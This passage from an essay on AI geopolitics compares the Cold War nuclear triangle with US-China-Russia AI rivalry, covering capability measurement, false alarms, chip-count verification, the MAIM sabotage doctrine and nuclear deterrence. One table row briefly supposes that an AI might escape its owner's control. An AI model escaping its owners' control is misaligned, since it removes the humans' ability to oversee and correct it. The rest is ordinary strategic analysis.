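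However, DeepSeek had publicly previewed its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published a technical report on V3, the model on which R1 was built. The report gave the chip-hours used in the final training run. The low cost figure that startled investors came from that report and excluded earlier research and failed experiments. So R1 is a better example of people failing to weigh public evidence than of evidence being unavailable. It is also only second-hand evidence about the intelligence agencies, because what officials say in public may differ from what their analysts told them in private.

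Vaynman and Volpe, by contrast, expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have strong commercial reasons to publicise what they achieve. R1 partly supports this view, since DeepSeek published the model's weights at once. But such publicity comes when a model is finished, and a government that wants to respond to a shift in power before it happens needs to know months earlier. A company that thought its rivals might sabotage it would also have a reason to keep quiet for longer.

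Khrushchev misled analysts in the 1950s by exaggerating his missile force because he wanted the Americans to fear it. If the leader in AI risks attack, it gains instead by appearing to lag, and Arnold expects governments to spread false information to create that impression, perhaps with AI's help. But companies raising money gain by exaggerating. As Karl Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they attract investment by talking up what AGI will do, and they are heard more on the subject than the American government. An analyst in Beijing reading an American company's announcement would have to guess whether the company had inflated it for investors or toned it down for security.

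### When testers disagree about the same model

Even a rival that obtained the model itself would have to work out how good it was, and organisations that specialise in this often produce inconsistent results. In June 2026, METR published three different time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. In *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (March 2026), METR had corrected its method and cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%, although the models themselves had not changed.

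The scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 are further apart. This benchmark, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026 the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that manages what a model remembers and does. The first harness treats every company's model alike, while the second uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory.

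Both scores are valid. ARC Prize treats the lower one as the fair comparison between companies, but a general assessing what Astra could do for an adversary would care more about the higher one, because the adversary would use the best harness it had. A rival that stole the weights without the harness might therefore badly underestimate the model. Nuclear weapons posed a similar problem, because their accuracy also depended on equipment that outsiders could not inspect. But a warhead likely to miss a silo by a few hundred metres could still destroy a city, which was usually enough for deterrence. Governments have no similar minimum for judging how much a model is worth.

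Both discrepancies concern public tests of commercial models, run by people who had the developer's cooperation. Governments have classified tests and can study a rival's systems in use, so they may learn things that no benchmark shows. But they would be measuring systems whose owners were trying to mislead them.

### Watching for a breakthrough

Arnold also worries that a breakthrough might arrive before intelligence agencies can collect and interpret the signs of it, a serious concern given how quickly measured capabilities now double. He adds that at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, often at several sites, and anyone trying to follow the whole effort would have to monitor each one. He thinks China can still monitor American work more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese work, because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese firms have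 close ties to a state that is good at counterintelligence. However, Chinese firms release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine.

Monitoring a rival can itself cause trouble. The U-2 shot down in 1960 wrecked a summit in Paris, and satellites were easier to tolerate partly because they did not cross anyone's airspace. Spying on AI development poses a more serious problem because a spy who can read a laboratory's training code to judge its progress can also steal it, whereas a photograph of a silo does not help anyone build a missile. The laboratory's government cannot tell whether an intruder came to measure or to steal, and Arnold doubts that either side would tolerate such spying for the sake of stability.

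Even a good warning system would often be wrong, for a reason that has little to do with AI. Suppose that 5% of rivals are near a breakthrough at any given time. The system raises an alarm for 80% of these, and it also raises one for 10% of the others. Of 1,000 rivals, 50 are near a breakthrough and 40 of those set off the alarm. So do 95 of the remaining 950. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

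0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 40/135 ≈ 0.30.

Seven alarms in ten are false because far more rivals could set one off by mistake than would set one off correctly. Catching every true case would raise the share of true alarms only from 30% to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. A second alarm from an independent source would raise it to 77%, but two systems that both watch chip purchases are not independent, because the same cloud-computing project would fool them both.

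These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows why an alarm that is probably false might still start a war. If the alarm has a 30% chance of being real, a government that cares only about the outcome would attack if it thought missing a real breakthrough was more than about 2.4 times as bad as attacking by mistake. Arnold argues that a government that expects the winner to dominate the world would put the ratio far higher. Each side also knows that the other may be making the same calculation, which gives it a reason to strike first.

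A third power makes false alarms more common. Two rivals watching each other make two assessments per round, while three powers all watching one another make six. If nobody is near a breakthrough and each assessment has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding one, the chance of at least one false alarm per round is 19% with two powers and 47% with three. A third power could help by sharing what it knew, as Kissinger did with Ye, but it would have its own interests in what the others believed.

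How leaders would behave with this kind of information is mostly guesswork. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors would use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival and how their beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they will take. RAND has only begun to play it and offers initial observations and hypotheses.

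### The arms-control dead zone

The superpowers supplemented their own observation with agreements. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspections under an agreement wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about AI, because it lies in a "dead zone" of technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. The civilian and military versions look alike, so a quick inspection can't tell them apart, and the technology is used in so much of the economy and the armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

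Nuclear technology doesn't have the second problem. IAEA inspectors can examine a power station closely without learning much about the host country's tanks or aircraft. To verify what a general-purpose AI model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. A state that allowed this would show its rival how to find weaknesses in its forces and copy its industry, so it would probably refuse even if it wanted the agreement.

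AI may also push other weapons into the dead zone. Ships and aircraft have been easy to classify because a warship or a fighter has to be designed around its crew. A crewless cargo ship with hidden missile launchers might look like any other cargo ship. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to shorten some such conversions from months to hours.

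Policy made weapons easier to recognise in the case of the silos and space rockets, and they argue that it could do so again. They propose a "cartel" of the leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. They prefer this to a bargain between Washington and Beijing because too many other states and firms matter. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct chips or isolated networks, and require them to make decisions in ways that auditors can follow. Anyone who wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to accept the same rules.

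They think companies would join for commercial reasons. Timber firms accept certification because certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies backed the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, governments provide customs checks that no company could run alone.

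These motives are plausible, but the proposal is more useful for recognising weapons than for measuring strength. A watermark identifies a system whose owner has declared it to be military. It doesn't help rivals detect an unmarked copy on another network or judge how capable either copy is. Vaynman and Volpe reply in part by citing Iran, which found it harder to hide its nuclear activities because it had already accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspectors there were looking for material and large equipment, and an undeclared copy of a model can leave far less physical evidence.

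The cartel also depends on conditions that are in doubt. Vaynman and Volpe say that a secret lead must be short-lived, cheating must bring only a limited advantage, and the first state to reach AGI must be unable to eliminate its adversaries. If a lead of a few months gave a state a large advantage, states would gain by cheating and the cartel would fail. It is best suited to a world where measuring rivals precisely is not very urgent.

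### Counting chips

Researchers who work on verifying compute accept that nobody can inspect an idea, and propose counting the hardware that turns ideas into models. They disagree with Vaynman and Volpe's claim that AI development has none of the choke points that come with specialised manufacturing. The most advanced chips come from a very concentrated supply chain, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

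The most detailed recent scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it. The measures are meant to stop the race, but rivals would learn a good deal about one another from them even if the race continued.

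The coalition would first locate existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, then track new chips from the factory and monitor how owners used them. Training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times the limit. The most computing power anyone could keep outside a monitored site would be the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia training chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

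The arithmetic behind the last rule is simple. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need two years to reach 10²⁴, while a thousand need twelve days. Inspections can therefore still work if they miss a few small clusters, but not if they miss one medium-sized cluster. That standard is demanding because a thousand chips would fit in a modest building, though a state would have much more trouble hiding hundreds of thousands.

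Better algorithms weaken any such limit. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance each year, a training run at the legal ceiling would match R1 after two years. Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research into algorithms, but satellites cannot see that research. They also want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that can distinguish training from ordinary use. These have yet to be developed, and until they are, inspectors would need continuous physical access. They believe the scheme would be technically sufficient today, though no pair of rivals has tried it, and they admit that the political will for it does not exist.

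A count of chips would still be useful, because it would put a rough upper limit on the size of a rival's next training run, much as a count of launchers put a limit on how many missiles could arrive in a first attack. It would also prevent some false alarms, such as the one about the cloud-computing service. But it would leave uncertain how much capability the rival gets from each chip, and that uncertainty caused the surprise over R1.

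Verification also depends on how well each state oversees its own AI industry. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their AI industries and then choose repeatedly whether to show restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. The model implies that a government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. It also implies that whether restraint is possible depends on the rival that has more to lose from transparency, and that restraint can fail merely because one side doubts that the other will let itself be checked.

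In the same model, verification deters cheating less as AGI approaches, because less time is left to punish it. As a rough illustration, suppose cheating brings a gain equal to six months of the benefits of cooperation, and a rival that detects it withdraws those benefits until AGI arrives. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat deters cheating only while AGI is more than a year away. With a 90% chance, it works until about seven months before AGI. In the last six months, even certain detection is not enough. RAND suggests agreeing in advance on consequences that would continue after AGI, but a state that expected AGI to make it dominant might not take them seriously.

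The superpowers could leave China out of SALT I because its missile force was tiny and growing slowly. Outsiders would matter much sooner to an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

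## Does AI offer a small power what a small nuclear arsenal did?

China was part of the triangle even though its nuclear force was smaller than either superpower would have accepted for itself. In 1970 it had about 50 warheads, while each superpower had more than 10,000. Such a small force could still deter an attack because each warhead can do so much damage. An attacker that destroyed nine-tenths of the Chinese force might still lose a city or two, and few political aims are worth that. China therefore did not need parity to be reasonably safe.

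McGeorge Bundy, who had looked for ways to stop the Chinese bomb while at the White House, wrote in 1969 that any decision bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities would look in advance like a catastrophic blunder. Chinese leaders planned on much the same assumption. On the day of their first test they promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and afterwards they built missiles slowly and worked hard to hide them.

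### Twenty missiles

If a state has 20 missiles and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*²⁰.

If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, at least one survives 88% of the time. If the chance is 99%, the figure falls to 18%. To be 95% sure of destroying all 20, the attacker needs about a 99.7% chance against each. Even an 18% chance that a missile survives might deter a Soviet leader who had no urgent reason to attack, though perhaps not one who thought war with China was coming anyway.

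The 88% figure depends heavily on the assumption that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. An attacker might instead have a 90% chance of knowing where every missile is and destroying them all, and a 10% chance of knowing nothing and destroying none. Each missile would still have a 90% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that any survive would be only 10%. A small force is much safer if no single discovery can expose all of it.

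Missile defences also matter more to a small force than to a large one. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced a light missile defence aimed at China, which did not yet have a missile that could reach the United States. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed alongside the SALT I freeze, limited the superpowers to two defended sites each. They wanted to protect their ability to retaliate against each other, but the treaty also kept China's few missiles useful.

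McNamara's standard for assured destruction was far more demanding than Bundy's. By the late 1960s he wanted American forces to be able to absorb a first strike and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads arriving on their targets would kill about 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling that to 800 would raise those figures only to 39% and 77%. China could not have come close to McNamara's standard even if all 50 of its warheads had arrived.

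The standard was partly a budgeting device. McNamara needed a reason to refuse the armed services more missiles, and he could argue that beyond a certain point extra warheads added little damage. American forces also had to protect allies, and Moscow might doubt that Washington would risk New York for West Berlin. China needed a smaller force because it only had to deter an attack on itself.

In the crisis of 1969, China's size and army probably protected it as much as its small nuclear arsenal did. The arsenal became better protection as China built longer-range missiles and spread them out.

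### Could a weaker AI retaliate?

The argument that AI offers no equivalent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An advantage in AI is relative, so what a model is worth in a conflict depends on how good the rival's model is.
2. A weaker AI may achieve nothing at all against a stronger one.
3. A small AI force therefore guarantees no retaliation.

A hydrogen bomb does the same damage to a city however many bombs the victim owns. Much military AI is different, because the value of a system that plans air defence or guides drones depends on how much better it is than the system it faces. Delaney applies this to superintelligence in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He argues that there is no threshold that would give a country supremacy if it got there a week early, and that a country whose AI stays nearly as good as its rival's is unlikely to lose its independence.

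But some uses of AI are like a warhead in that they depend much less on being ahead of a rival. Relative advantage matters in direct contests, but a model that looks for flaws in a water company's old software only needs to be good enough for that software. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also expects AI to improve unevenly, reaching very high levels in some fields long before others. If he is right, a state could be well behind overall and still compete in a few areas that matter.

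A weaker AI could probably still do damage, because weak states already do damage with tools inferior to their victims'. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled some 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The worm used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and lost control of, and Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack.

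Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note the same delay between developing a fix and installing it in critical infrastructure. A stronger AI might find every flaw in a country's power grid, but the country would still have to wait for hundreds of operators to install the fixes. A society that runs its hospitals, banks and armed forces on AI also gives a retaliator more targets. The stronger power could have more to lose from an exchange of cyberattacks.

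WannaCry also shows why this falls short of assured destruction. Every copy of the worm checked for the same unregistered web address, and a security researcher largely stopped its spread within hours by registering that address. Cyber weapons that share a weakness can all be disabled at once, just as missiles can all be destroyed if an attacker knows where they are. A state with better AI would have an advantage in finding such weaknesses. It is also hard for a state to prove that its cyber weapon works, because a demonstration shows the other side what to repair, while a missile test frightens a rival without helping it much.

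The damage each weapon does also matters. One surviving missile can destroy a city, but one successful intrusion might only cause a blackout lasting a few hours. Suppose a state has 20 prepared cyberattacks, each with an independent 10% chance of still working when needed. The chance that at least one works is 88%, as with the missiles. But if at least five must work at once to cause unacceptable damage, the chance of causing it is only 4%.

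So a weaker AI power can hurt a stronger one but can't deter it, because deterrence depends on being able to promise that harm. This conclusion applies only to states with no other means of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think a state behind in AI could probably still protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. A state with neither frontier AI nor nuclear weapons doesn't have that option.

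### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The leading candidate for an AI equivalent of a small nuclear arsenal is MAIM, the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. A weaker state could make this threat even if its AI could not defeat the stronger state's. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

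They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond. It could not reassure its rivals with any promise about how it would use those weapons, which is the commitment problem that Powell described. The rivals would therefore prefer to sabotage the project while they still could. If every leading state expects this, none gains by making an obvious bid for dominance, and all hold back.

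*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development done entirely by AI systems. A small lead could grow very quickly once such a recursion began. The paper also argues that sabotage would work, because frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

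MAIM is attractive as a substitute for a small arsenal because none of this requires parity. A state might be years behind in AI and still have good hackers and long-range missiles. It would not necessarily lose them if a rival attacked its AI project. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that sabotaging a rival's project does not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

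The proposed attacks become more severe in steps:

- In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints its developers.
- Overt cyberattacks disable the equipment on which a data centre depends, such as cooling or power.
- Physical attacks destroy data centres or the power stations that supply them.
- In broader hostilities, the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

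Each step gives the other side a chance to stop before the next one, and lets the saboteur find out whether a mild measure is enough.

A stable version requires skilled saboteurs, but rivals must also see one another's projects well enough to know when to act, and share some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss this in advance and eventually permit inspections. They also want states not to protect their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney similarly suggests that supporters of MAIM build data centres far from towns and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and not use the strongest cybersecurity.

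In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the superpowers deliberately left their cities exposed to missile attack, which also benefited weaker states that never signed it. An agreement among the AI leaders to leave their data centres vulnerable could benefit weaker states in the same way. It would be harder to sustain, however, because ordinary good security already protects AI companies against thieves and competitors, whereas missile defence in 1972 was expensive and worked badly.

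### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM misleadingly resembles MAD, the usual abbreviation of mutual assured destruction. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas in MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja write, states disrupt a project when they perceive an imminent threat, "not in response to an attack". Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it pre-emption, but the target may still be months from having anything it could use, which makes the attack preventive.

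The close parallel in the triangle's history is Washington's plan to destroy China's nuclear program before it produced a weapon, rather than the arsenal China later built. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this plan.

The difference also affects what a government must do when it is uncertain. A state with a secure second-strike force can wait out an ambiguous warning because it will still be able to retaliate later, whereas a state that relies on sabotage may lose its chance by waiting. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when stability came from the fact that neither side could gain by striking first.

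A sabotage threat also protects against fewer dangers than a nuclear arsenal does. China's warheads discouraged any large attack on China, for any reason, for as long as China kept them. The threat to sabotage a project addresses only the danger from that project, and it stops working once the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept part of this, and hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

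### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which RAND published within days of it. They doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They thought neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and that a state which reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. They also feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeated the main points in a later essay.

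How easily a project can be sabotaged depends less on how many sites it has than on how many it can lose and still finish. The missile arithmetic applies here in reverse. If a project has 20 sites and can finish at any one of them, a saboteur that disables each with probability 0.9 still fails 88% of the time. If the project needs at least 15 of the 20, a saboteur that disables each with probability only 0.3 stops it 58% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is therefore stronger while training a frontier model takes most of a developer's chips in a few large buildings. Wildeford and Delaney expect distributed training and hardened sites to weaken it.

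Hendrycks and Khoja answer the hair-trigger objection by arguing that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They see discussing escalation steps and red lines as a way to reduce a danger that already exists. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the incentive to attack, but it is less convincing on whether a doctrine of sabotage would strengthen that incentive, since governments tend to prepare for what their doctrine leads them to expect.

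Rehman and colleagues had another objection, which has to do with costs. A state that gives up its project under threat loses the project, and so does a state that carries on and suffers an attack. It might as well carry on. We can make this more precise with a few quantities:

- *G* is what the state gains if its bid for dominance succeeds.
- *s* is the probability that sabotage stops the bid.
- *L* is the cost of losing the project, and *X* is any further damage the attacker does.
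- *h* is the cost of halting voluntarily.

Carrying on is worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *s*(*L* + *X*), and halting is worth −*h*. The threat deters only if

*s* > (*G* + *h*)/(*G* + *L* + *X*).

With *G* = 9 and *L* = 1, the right-hand side is 1 if halting is as bad for the state as losing the project and the attacker does no further damage, so even near-certain sabotage would not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would push a state towards less dangerous methods, which suggests that the state could keep much of its AI industry. If the loss from halting is then only 0.2, sabotage must succeed more than 92% of the time to deter, which is still demanding. Further damage has a much larger effect. With *X* = 10 and the same loss from halting, the threshold falls to 46%.

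David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He distinguishes deterrence by denial, in which the opponent expects to fail, from deterrence by punishment, in which it expects to suffer even if it succeeds. He argues that MAIM is presented as denial but that sabotage mostly causes delay. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going more slowly. He thinks deterring a determined rival would require threatening broader punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

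He admits that his sample of exercises is small. Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that slowing a rival is useful in itself, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research, and because its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. Delay helps a close competitor most. If China is six months behind, a six-month interruption of American work could erase the gap.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason to separate sabotage from deterrence. In MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent a bid for dominance, so that few attacks take place. But in the paper's simplest game-theory model, the dominant equilibrium is for the United States and China to sabotage each other, even though both would grow fastest by cooperating.

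### Red lines and credibility

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with MAD on seven points. The replies in the table come from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| What helped nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear strike is an obvious red line | AI progress has no such line | Ambiguous threats can deter, and talks can clarify them |
| Victims see missiles coming | Developers may hide or disperse their projects | Frontier data centres are large and hot |
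| Victims know who attacked | AI could help attackers hide their identity | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| The means of retaliation survive | AI attacks might disable them | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost always works | Developers can rebuild or relocate | Defending against sabotage takes time and money |
| Owners keep control of their weapons | AI might escape its owner's control | That danger gives other states more reason to intervene |
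| Both sides understand the logic | Few governments have accepted MAIM | Norms change, and MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The reply about retaliation answers an objection to MAIM, but it also weakens the case that MAIM can replace a small arsenal. If MAIM does not require a state to be able to survive an attack and strike back, it does not give a weak state the protection that China's few missiles gave China.

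Abecassis argues that because AI research is automated by degrees, a state can approach full automation without taking any single step that justifies an attack. Recursive self-improvement might also proceed too fast for a rival to notice and respond. He finds it circular to suggest that threats of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections, because without inspections the state making the threat cannot tell when to carry it out. Arnold's objection in AI Frontiers that algorithmic progress can be hidden adds to the difficulty. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, which outsiders can monitor.

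Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If the interval proves shorter, they would use inspections to support earlier red lines, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The sides still disagree about the drawbacks of an early line, which is easier to monitor but rules out a good deal of useful AI that nobody would go to war over.

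States might not carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that an American lead in AI was less dangerous than trying to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to argue that vague threats work, since nobody has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. Both readings are plausible, and together they suggest that a vague threat from Washington could deter the attacks on which MAIM depends.

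Beliefs about AI would also affect a government's nerve. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. These results come from Americans in a game and are not evidence of how Chinese or Russian leaders would behave.

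Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American work by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of all three. These are personal judgements and not fully independent, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

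### A third power that can only sabotage

Most of this debate concerns the United States and China, but Russia may be unable to build frontier AI and still be able to damage other countries' projects. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to damage them, because it cannot hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it gave up hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

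Such a state would meet Dittmer's preconditions for a place in a triangle, because the other two states could not ignore it. In that limited sense, the ability to sabotage could have the same effect as China's first warheads.

A state with no frontier AI project would be a more awkward member of a deterrence arrangement like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Two states with frontier projects can each offer to slow down if the other does, but a state without one has nothing comparable to give up. It also has no project for its rivals to threaten, so the threat of sabotage would not be mutual. Its rivals would need to deter it with other weapons or offer it a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

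Russia's task is also harder than that of a close competitor such as China, which could sabotage American work for six months and use the time to catch up. Russia would gain time but would still be behind, and it would have to stop both the United States and China. If it has a 70% chance of stopping each one, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping both is 49%. It would then have to stop both again when they rebuilt.

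A small power's position might not improve over time either. China's arsenal became harder to destroy over the years, but a saboteur may have less access as the leading powers strengthen their security, partly by using better AI. A state that expected this would have an incentive to attack early, for the reason Powell gives. The chance of going unidentified would add to the temptation, since each leading power might suspect the other.

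States without even this capacity have fewer options. In a podcast interview that Tom Reed wrote up, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues that countries with frontier AI will pull further ahead, leaving the others as customers with little economic leverage. He proposes that middle powers build their own frontier models together, at a cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. China's small nuclear arsenal was expensive, but it didn't have to keep up with the American one to remain effective.

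### Surviving an attack instead of threatening one

Two proposals from RAND draw on a different part of the Cold War. One, Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, aims to restore something like guaranteed retaliation. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. It would make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, partly by dispersing and protecting data centres, keeping spare capacity, and training people to run essential services when systems fail. A state that could absorb an attack and still respond, with whatever tools it had, would not need to strike first.

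Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment brings a decisive advantage. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. If recursive self-improvement produced a large lead within months, spare capacity and promises would be less reassuring. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hardened, opaque race would invite panic. Mazarr agrees that perceptions could become dangerous, but he thinks leaders would see that progress was gradual and that this would calm most of them.

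*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach. To nuclear planners, "riding out" an attack means absorbing it before responding. The paper recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The aim is to keep the United States out of disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's plan requires more of rivals because it includes reciprocal promises, while one country could carry out much of the Rideout strategy alone.

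MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, but both plans would protect them. If the United States protected its data centres, a power that could only sabotage them would lose much of its leverage, and it might attack before the protections were in place. The promises Mazarr proposes might reduce that risk, but he designed them for Washington and Beijing.

Weaker states could adopt parts of the same approach. A country doesn't need a frontier model to keep manual controls on its power grid or to store spare transformers. Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026, suggests that resilience could help countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. But China's arsenal made it possible to do unacceptable damage in return as well as to withstand an attack. To retaliate like that, a state with weak AI would still need some other weapon, such as Russia's nuclear missiles. A state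 without nuclear missiles could limit the harm from an attack but would be much less able to deter a stronger rival from attacking.

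## Would nuclear weapons still deter attack among AI-armed powers?

The most serious objection to contrasting a world of AI-armed powers with the Cold War is that the United States, China and Russia would still have their nuclear weapons. If each could still destroy a rival's cities after suffering a first strike, a lead in AI would not let one conquer another, however fast the lead grew and however hard it was to measure.

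### Three arsenals without limits

The three arsenals are much closer in size than they were during the triangle. The 2026 figures below are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as given in Kommersant's *Три в уме*.

| | Warheads, 1970 | Warheads, 2026 | Per Chinese warhead, 1970 | Per Chinese warhead, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26,000 | 3,700 | 520 | 6 |
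| Soviet Union / Russia | 11,700 | 4,400 | 230 | 7 |
| China | 50 | 620 | 1 | 1 |

The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads is still changing slowly. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine nuclear-armed states added about 130 warheads to their stockpiles in 2025. China's arsenal is growing fastest. According to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three northern silo fields by January 2026, and could have as many intercontinental missiles as either the United States or Russia by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country has today.

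No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a time, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that Washington wasn't interested while China was building up. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no date for the talks and did not mention cuts, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev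 nuclear pledge*.

In 1972 the superpowers could agree on limits to their nuclear arsenals without China. Agreement is harder with three large arsenals. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) discusses this situation from the American side. If each power wanted as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of numbers could satisfy all three. This problem matters less if a modest force that can survive an attack is enough to deter one.

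### Fearon's argument

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that such a force will remain enough to deter attack. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's 1966 point that an army once had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities at will, but a nuclear missile can reach the cities while those forces are intact. North Korea has about 7% of America's population, a tiny economy and, according to an estimate reported by the German broadcaster DW, about 60 warheads. Before 1945, a country that small would have needed a powerful ally to deter an American invasion.

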